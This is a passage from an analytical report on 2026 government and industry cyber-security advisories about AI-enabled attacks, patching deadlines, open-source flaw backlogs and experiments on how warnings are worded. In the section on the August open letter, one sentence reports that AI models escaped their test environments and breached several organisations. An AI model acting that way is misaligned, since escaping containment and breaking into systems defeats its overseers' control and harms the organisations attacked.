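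A firm that has kept an unsupported system for ten years usually has a reason that another reminder won't remove. The replacement may cost too much, or the only program that runs a factory machine may not work on anything newer. The Next Web also pointed out that the Five Eyes statement came with no fixed deadline and no regulatory mechanism. Even CISA, one of the signatories, had trouble with basic security. In May, according to Gizmodo, the journalist Brian Krebs found that the agency had left readable usernames and passwords for its internal systems on GitHub, possibly for six months. CISA knew this was a bad idea, so ignorance can't have been the problem. It had also lost a third of its staff to layoffs after January 2025.

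The reply is that old advice can become more valuable. If AI raises the chance of an attack this year, a replacement that was not worth its cost in 2024 may be worth it in 2026, even though the instruction has not changed. The Next Web described this as the same advice with less time to act on it. This is a good argument for repeating the advice to people who can act on it and have been putting it off, but it does not help a firm that lacks the money or staff.

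### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August the AI companies issued their own warning in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa and Mastercard. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) called the list "unusually broad for a document of this kind" because it also included banks, insurers and security vendors.

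The signatories wrote that defenders had a "limited window". Unlike the Five Eyes agencies, they predicted a specific change, with AI-enabled attacks becoming "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. The UK's NCSC later reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which supports the prediction that attacks would become more widespread. The prediction about sophistication held up less well, because the attackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. The signatories did not say how long the window would last. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that organisations had "only" months to prepare, which is a fair inference from the signatories' statement.

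The letter's timing was awkward for some signatories. Crellin (2026) reported in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that it came after AI models had escaped their test environments and breached several organisations. The signatories did not mention this in the letter. They did ask AI companies to keep the identities of their agents "traceable and accountable", but someone who read only the letter would assume that the danger came entirely from criminals and hostile states.

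The signatories asked every organisation to treat security upgrades like an incident that takes precedence over everything except critical business operations. They did not say how long this should last, although the NCSC had learned in 2022 that security teams can't stay on alert indefinitely without making mistakes. In other respects the advice was more practical than much of what governments had published. The signatories accepted that some systems can't be patched without disrupting essential services, and suggested other protections for them. They also proposed measuring progress by how many organisations were protected and how quickly they contained attacks.

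The letter's signatories asked governments to fund defence and asked AI companies to provide "significant funding". IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) noted that the letter made no financial commitments. More than a hundred companies could hardly have agreed on a sum, and some of them may pay for such work separately. Still, many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so a call to put "cyber-capable AI in the hands of defenders" also advertises their products, and they benefit more from it if others pay for the work.

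### From advice to obligation

Several regulators were already providing a regulatory mechanism when The Next Web noted the lack of one, and the first were in Australia. On 30 April, APRA (2026) wrote to all the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises. It told them to note ASD's current advice on frontier AI, linked in a footnote, and to patch in good time. It also warned that firms that managed AI risks badly would face stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement.

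In late 2025, before Mythos was public, APRA examined a group of large institutions and found that their patching timetables did not consistently keep pace with the threat. The letter therefore did not depend on Anthropic's announcement, although APRA named Mythos as an example.

ASIC followed on 8 May with an open letter to the firms it licenses, asking them to table it at board level. In the accompanying release, it told them not to wait for advanced AI tools before improving their basic security. *The clock is at a minute to midnight*, a note from the law firm Clayton Utz (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), connected the letter with a A$2.5 million penalty that ASIC had secured against FIIG Securities less than a fortnight earlier. The penalty was for cyber security failures under the general obligations of FIIG's licence, so ASIC did not need a rule about AI to penalise a firm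 for weak security. A firm whose directors have discussed the letter will struggle to argue later that an attack was unforeseeable.

In the US, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (June 2026) turned part of the advice into deadlines for federal agencies. It bases the urgency of each fix on whether the system can be reached from the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit, and whether the exploit gives total or only partial control of the system. A flaw is most urgent when it is on an internet-facing system, is on the list, can be exploited automatically from start to finish, and gives the attacker total control. The same flaw on an isolated test machine can wait.

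The shortest deadline is three days, and ExecutiveGov reported that agencies had 180 days to start meeting the new timetable. That period ends on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, set the same date for its suppliers to adopt matching rules, which extends the directive to companies that CISA has no direct authority over. It is unclear how much effect the deadlines will have. Under CISA's previous directive, agencies had to report on their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

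CISA's approach also differs from that of ASD, which had asked businesses to consider installing every patch. If attackers start chaining minor flaws, as ASD feared, agencies that follow CISA's directive will have deliberately left some of those flaws unpatched. But a team that receives two hundred patches a week and can install only fifty has to leave some flaws open under either policy, and choosing by risk seems better than choosing by date. The autumn's attacks don't show which approach works better, since many of them did not depend on a missing patch.

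### Twelve hours, where feasible

India's CERT-In set the shortest deadlines for fixing flaws. In April it asked for critical flaws to be fixed within 24 hours. A month later, its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) replaced this with a graded table of deadlines.

| Type of flaw | Indicative time |
|---|---|
| Known to be exploited, on internet-facing and most critical systems | 12 hours where feasible |
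| Critical, reachable from outside | 1 day |
| Known to be exploited, on internal systems | 1 day, unless the organisation documents other protections |
| Critical, on high-value internal systems | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days, depending on risk |
| No patch available | Temporary measures, such as isolating the system |

CERT-In called these times "indicative". For the two most urgent types, it also accepted mitigation or removing the system from exposure in place of a patch, which makes the timetable much more realistic than it sounds. A hospital that disconnects a vulnerable server from the internet within 12 hours has done what CERT-In asked, even if the patch takes another week.

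Two accounts of CERT-In's advice made it sound stricter than it was. The Hacker News (2026) put the words "CERT-In mandates" in the web address of its article, though the article itself reported that organisations "should" act within 12 hours "where applicable". JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026), a note from an Indian law firm, kept "where feasible" but told clients that critical exposed flaws "should be patched" within a day, leaving out the alternatives of mitigating the flaw or removing the exposure.

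JSA said the blueprint is guidance and not binding regulation, but described it as "a detailed operational benchmark" and a sign of what regulators would come to expect. This view rests on the standard of care. In many legal systems, a court deciding whether a firm was negligent asks what a reasonable firm would have done in its place, and the court can consult official guidance, among other sources, to answer that. A voluntary timetable can therefore acquire some legal weight without a new law.

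JSA cites no ruling in which this has happened with an AI advisory, so for now it is a plausible forecast. After a breach, a claimant's lawyer will prefer to cite a table of deadlines in hours rather than a general duty to be careful. The defendant can reasonably rely on the words "where feasible" if it can show what it tried and why that failed. Firms may write many memos to document this, a burden that CERT-In probably did not intend. The blueprint also lists among its recommendations the duty to report incidents within six hours, which is one of CERT-In's binding directions. A reader who does not know the law could easily think that the whole document is compulsory, or that all of it is optional.

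### What organisations did

The most direct evidence of how firms responded comes from Australia. In June and July 2026, APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations, including banks, insurers, mortgage brokers and their suppliers. *Insights from the APRA-ASIC Industry Roundtables* (2026) reports high and growing awareness of the risk, and a need to turn awareness into action. Participants said boards had become more interested, and that for many of them Anthropic's blog post about Mythos had been a "crystallising moment".

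The regulators organised this as a conversation rather than a survey, with ASD's support, and the published account does not give the number of firms that had changed anything. People speaking in front of a body that can fine them have good reason to sound concerned but less reason to admit that they are behind, so the admission that action lagged is more believable than the enthusiasm. Directors remembered a company's blog post, even though official agencies had been warning about AI for two years by then and APRA had sent its own letter only weeks after the post.

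The roundtables led larger firms to arrange workshops for smaller ones. Separately, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia promised to share its knowledge with smaller lenders, according to Cyber Daily. The bank has ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it a head start over most of those lenders.

Figures on patching are also available, but they describe the situation before the warnings. Tenable quoted the 2026 edition of a yearly data breach report by Verizon, a US telecoms company, which found that organisations had fully remediated a smaller share of the flaws in CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 than the 38% of the year before. Verizon sells security services and Tenable sells tools for finding unpatched systems, so both profit when customers worry about patching, but neither had an obvious reason to prefer a fall to a steadily bad result.

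A firm that has fixed a flaw on 99 of its 100 servers has not "fully" remediated it, though it is much safer than a firm that has fixed none. Even so, attackers were known to be using these flaws, patches or other fixes were mostly available, and firms had not finished fixing well over half of them. The figure can't show whether the 2026 warnings made a difference, only that firms were far from patching every day when ASD suggested it.

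Meanwhile, the number of patches was growing. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times as many as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own number to keep rising for some time. A firm that installed patches no faster than before would have fallen further behind.

### The maintainers' backlog

Much of the world's software depends on open-source components, often maintained by volunteers. AI-driven discovery of flaws overloaded these maintainers first. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to them, and it knew of 75 that they had patched. For 175 of the 530, the severity rating came from the model alone.

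Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number, which partly answer Schneier. Most of the reports were still within the 90-day period, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and maintainers could not keep up. They were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

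Later figures show how the queue developed. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list for security professionals, carried the dashboard's totals for all severities on 22 May, and Anthropic published the corresponding totals for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
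| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, which supports Anthropic's first explanation, but the number awaiting a patch roughly tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they released about three known patches a day. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without an outside check, so some of the remaining reports will be mistaken but still take time to read.

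Anthropic also said that serious bugs found by Mythos take two weeks on average to patch. That average probably covers only bugs that have already been fixed, in which case it will rise as maintainers finish the slower ones. Companies with paid staff do much better. In the first three weeks after Claude Security's launch, customers used one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to these companies fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually go through volunteers and a disclosure process.

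Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting of flaws. Whether it should have done so probably depends on how severe the flaws were. Once a maintainer has no spare time, extra reports don't produce extra patches, and each report is another document that could leak. But delaying a report can leave the flaw in the software for longer. VulnCheck found 18 cases in which someone had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Those finders meant well, but an attacker with a good model could find the same flaws. Reporting the worst flaws immediately and holding back the trivial ones would respect maintainers' limits while still alerting them to the dangerous ones. Anthropic says it does prioritize critical and high-severity flaws.

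More people to do the work would help more than better prioritization. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urged Congress to fund support for the open-source community, small businesses and local utilities, the groups least able to follow the advice. Firms also still have work to do on the 629 flaws that Anthropic counts as patched, because it counts a flaw once maintainers have released a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

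## Experiments on how people respond to warnings

Journalists read the Five Eyes forecast of "months" in several ways, but news coverage can't show whether different wording would have led more firms to act. Experiments can help because they compare how randomly chosen groups respond to different versions of a message. The most relevant ones concern climate reports, unemployment figures, icy roads and vulnerable servers. None tested a warning about AI, so applying them to the 2026 advisories takes some guesswork.

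### What readers take "very likely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a scale similar to the UK's probability yardstick. On the IPCC's scale, "very likely" means a probability above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand it that way. They showed 13 sentences, most taken unchanged from the panel's 2007 report, to 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, who estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey.

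A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean a probability below 70%, and estimates were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the text gave no numbers, the median estimate for "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as less than 10%, was 33%. Letting some participants open a table of definitions whenever they liked helped only a little. Printing the range beside each phrase helped more, cutting the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

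*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey that found the same pattern outside Illinois. It drew almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, and in every sample people read the phrases as closer to 50% than intended. Adding numbers also led speakers of different languages to interpret the phrases more similarly, which would help agencies that read and borrow from each other's warnings.

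Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, came closer to cyber advisories by using sentences from US intelligence reports. Their 924 participants were members of the public, about half of them in Australia. The researchers measured how much the range each person had in mind for a phrase overlapped with the official range. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the numbers followed in brackets. A link to a table and a pop-up box helped much less, probably because few people use them. In the earlier multinational survey, according to Wintle and colleagues, participants opened the table only about one time in eight.

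This applies to the NCSC's forecast that AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028. The agency should print "80% to 90%" next to the phrase every time and not count on readers to look it up. One journalist shortened "highly likely" to "likely", but might have kept the number if it had been there.

The UK's phrases may be easier to understand than the IPCC's. When the Illinois volunteers saw "very likely" without numbers, their median estimate was 86%, which is below the IPCC's range for that phrase but would fall within the UK's range for "highly likely". Many individual readers could still misread a phrase even if the median is within the intended range.

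Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, which covers avalanche forecasts in Scotland, reports that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8 slopes in 100. This may be because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche feels high. The sample is very small, but security staff may well read "likely" the same way when the event is losing their whole network.

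A more basic problem with the Five Eyes forecast of "months" is that it names no event. Budescu and colleagues advised authors to define an event as precisely as possible before giving its probability. In their experiment, people took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. The two sentences differed in other ways, so the vagueness of "the most extreme" may not be the cause. If it is, leaving the event undefined could make a forecast sound more certain than intended.

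Vague wording is understandable because six agency heads signed the statement, and it can hide disagreements that a single number would expose. A wide probability range can also hide them, so the agencies could have named an event, such as criminals using AI agents to break into companies, and given it a 40% to 80% chance of happening within a year.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

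Agencies may worry that readers will stop believing them if they admit how little they know. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read, instead of a range, that there was "some uncertainty" and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global warming.

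Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.5 when no uncertainty was stated, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement. The researchers combined all four experiments and expressed the effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

| Effect on trust (*d*) | Range in numbers | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
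| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium. Giving a range therefore barely reduced trust in the source, while vaguely admitting uncertainty reduced it somewhat. The team also ran a trial on the BBC News website, in which 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% had no detectable effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

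These figures described the present, and people might react differently to a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). They showed 2,309 people in the UK either the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths or the number expected the following week. The forecast was 591 a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Even a range that wide did not significantly lower trust in the number or its source. A vague verbal caveat lowered trust in the number but not in the source. In a larger experiment, with 10,519 participants in 12 countries, the range did lower trust in the number, but by only 0.15 points out of seven.

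The Five Eyes agencies could therefore probably have written "three to eighteen months" without losing credibility, if that was what they believed.

Singapore's statement that there were "no indications" of misuse is harder to improve. CSA could truthfully have added that misuse might be going unnoticed, but this resembles the vague caveat that lowered trust. A more specific version would say how many recent intrusions the agency had examined, that none showed signs of such a model being used, and that such use often leaves none. The count might limit the loss of trust, as a range does for a statistic, though neither team tested such a statement.

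The experiments also give reason to doubt that single-word hedges work. Adding a word to a number, as in "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", did not make participants think the number was less certain. CSA Singapore hedged its claim about months and hours with one word, "reportedly". Readers may notice that word more than "estimated" because it concerns the claim's source rather than its precision. But an agency that wants readers to know it hasn't checked a claim would do better to say so in a full sentence.

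Some loss of trust is also reasonable, because trust should match the evidence. If an agency is relying only on a developer's announcement, readers should believe the claim a little less once they know that. None of these experiments measured whether people acted differently.

### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

Roulston and Smith's model implied that forecasters might do better by warning less often, because false alarms make people stop listening. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the idea with 354 students at the University of Washington. Each student played a road manager who decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worth it whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

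A computer gave recommendations to every student outside a control group, but the probability of frost at which it recommended salt varied by group. Half of the students who got recommendations also saw the probability of frost. The costs below are nightly averages. They count an unsalted night as $5,000 times the chance of frost, so that luck doesn't affect the comparison.

| Computer recommends salt from | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost, advice only | Cost, advice and probability |
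|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

A student who always followed the 20% advice would have paid $920 a night. The control group, which saw only a temperature forecast, paid $1,084. The group with the most false alarms and no probabilities paid the same amount, so advice with too many false alarms can apparently be worth nothing.

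Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% saved about $16 a night, which could easily be due to chance. Showing the probability saved about $59 and also made students follow the advice more. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers' conclusion that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. But the experiment provides little evidence about rare false alarms, because more than half of the recommendations in every group were false alarms.

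Giving a probability can make people less likely to act when the number is low. In an earlier version of the road game, salting was worthwhile once the chance of frost reached about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who didn't, presumably because 20% sounds safe. Explaining the arithmetic made no difference to how well the students decided. Similarly, a water company that ought to act at a 1% chance of attack might not act when an agency gives a 10% chance.

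*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) helps explain when a probability is useful. Students at two US universities played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. The loss came up half the time on average, so it usually made sense to pay when protection cost 25 tokens and to take the risk when it cost 75. Plain recommendations were better at keeping people to the usual choice, but probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it when a particular round called for that, because people lost faith in plain recommendations after false alarms. Giving both captured most of the benefit of each.

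Cyber advisories ask for both no-regret measures and expensive ones. For no-regret measures, such as fixing serious flaws on internet-facing systems, "patch these now" is enough. A probability would help most with an expensive request, such as CSA's on stolen credentials.

### Tornado warnings and deaths

Students who lose play money may not behave like people in danger. The evidence from tornadoes comes from people in real danger, but it is observational, meaning that nobody assigned places to have more or fewer false alarms.

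*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of tornado warnings were false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The analysis controlled for other influences on casualties, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in some unmeasured way that makes tornadoes deadlier there.

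If false alarms do lead to deaths, it is presumably because people learn to ignore warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto looked for this effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), using four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern US. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than that. The false alarm rate they perceived was unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate didn't predict whether they said they took shelter. Surprisingly, people who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to say they took shelter. Earlier survey research had found that the actual rate did predict behaviour, so the question remains open. Unlike death counts, surveys also depend on what people remember or are willing to admit.

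The tornado findings are even harder to apply to cyber warnings. A family in a tornado's predicted path knows within the hour whether the warning was false, but a company director who read in June that the timeline was months has no set point at which to judge the forecast. By December she might think the agencies were right or wrong depending on which news stories she had seen. If residents can't keep track of false tornado alarms, directors are unlikely to do better with forecasts that have no end date.

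### Frightening people and telling them what to do

Some of the 2026 warnings were meant to alarm. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 participants to see whether frightening messages work. Many of the studies were about health. On average, such messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (*d* = 0.29), so a typical person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. They found no circumstances in which fear backfired. The messages worked better when they also assured people that they could do something about the danger, and when they asked for a one-time action rather than a repeated one.

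In *Using protection motivation theory in the design of nudges to improve online security behavior*, Van Bavel, Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues (2019) tested different security messages on 2,024 internet users in five European countries. A frightening message about the consequences of careless behaviour made people behave more securely, but a message about how to reduce the risk worked significantly better. Combining the two worked no better than the practical message alone.

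The Five Eyes cyber security agencies combined threats and instructions unevenly. They told leaders to enforce strong authentication for access to critical systems and regularly review permissions, which a director can pass on to her staff the same day. They also wrote that "unsupported systems are easy targets" and called them "strategic liabilities". This may worry a director, but the only accompanying instruction is to "address" the systems. Advice on isolating an old machine would have been more useful to a hospital that can't afford to replace it, but the agencies gave that advice only in general terms under another heading.

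The finding about single actions suggests that fear alone would not easily persuade firms to adopt ASD's idea of patching every day. Persuading them to switch on automatic updates would be easier, since they have to decide only once.

### Telling one owner about one flaw

All of these messages went to people in general. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Li and colleagues, 2014) tested messages about particular machines. Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read data from a server's memory. About three weeks after the disclosure, the researchers scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable. They emailed a randomly chosen half of the owners first and the rest later. Before the second group got its emails, owners in the first had patched 39.5% of their servers, compared with 26.8% in the second.

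By then Heartbleed had been in the news around the world, so the trial roughly compared a general warning alone with one followed by a personal notice. The notice raised patching by nearly half.

Later trials were less encouraging. For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues wrote to thousands of network owners about exposed industrial systems and other problems. Messages worked best when they were detailed and went directly to the owner rather than through national response teams. But most recipients did nothing, many of the others fixed only part of the problem, and reminders didn't help. Part of the reason may be that these problems had received far less publicity than Heartbleed.

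Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, found that warnings about vulnerable websites failed mainly because the owners never saw them. They sent 35,832 reports, and recipients viewed only 2,064 of them, or 5.8%. About 40% of the owners who read a report fixed the flaw. After a month, 74.5% of the websites were still vulnerable.

In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) tested how the sender and framing of a notice affected whether the owners of 4,754 websites fixed a setting that broke data protection rules. Overall, 56.6% of owners who received a notice fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of those who didn't. The rate was 76.3% for a paper letter from legal researchers about compliance and 33.9% for an email from computer scientists about privacy. All these rates are higher because the problem was easy to fix,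 but the gap between the two messages suggests that Australia's regulators may get more action from a letter than ASD gets from a web page. A government agency's letters should also be more likely to be opened than letters from researchers.

In its first measure, CSA told organisations to make sure they had fixed all critical and high-severity flaws on internet-facing systems. A firm that has forgotten about a server will believe it has already complied. If CSA scanned for such servers and wrote to their owners, it would give the same advice in a form they could check. Some weaknesses that attackers exploited in the autumn, such as badly configured systems, are also visible from outside. Nobody can send such a notice about a new model's abilities, though, so precautionary advisories and personal notices must serve different purposes.

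### From individuals to boards and security teams

Most of these experiments measured one person's response within minutes. In a company, a director reads the warning, a finance department finds the money and a security team does the work. Clearer wording may help the director understand the warning but still change nothing if the team has no spare staff. A security team may also depend less on the wording because it knows more than the public about which threats are real, though the avalanche forecasters are a reason not to expect too much of that expertise.

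The road-salting students also made 60 decisions and saw the result of each immediately. A board might consider one AI advisory in a year and never learn whether it decided well. Repeated false alarms are therefore unlikely to erode its trust, but it also has little chance to learn how much weight to give a 20% forecast.

The findings on wording probably apply best to real advisories, because directors read the same language as everyone else and an agency can easily add a range after "highly likely". The notification trials are also close to the real situation, because the recipients were responsible for real systems and the researchers could see whether they fixed them. The size of the cry-wolf effect is much less certain outside the laboratory, since it depends on how often people get warnings and how they judge them afterwards.

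Agencies could answer some of these questions themselves. An agency could send an advisory that states a probability to half the firms on its mailing list and the same advisory without the probability to the other half, then scan their internet-facing systems a month later to see which had fixed the weakness. If 30% of firms normally fix a given weakness in that time and the agency wanted a good chance of detecting a rise to 35%, it would need about 1,400 firms in each group. Every firm would still get the full advice, and the next advisory could use whichever version had worked better.
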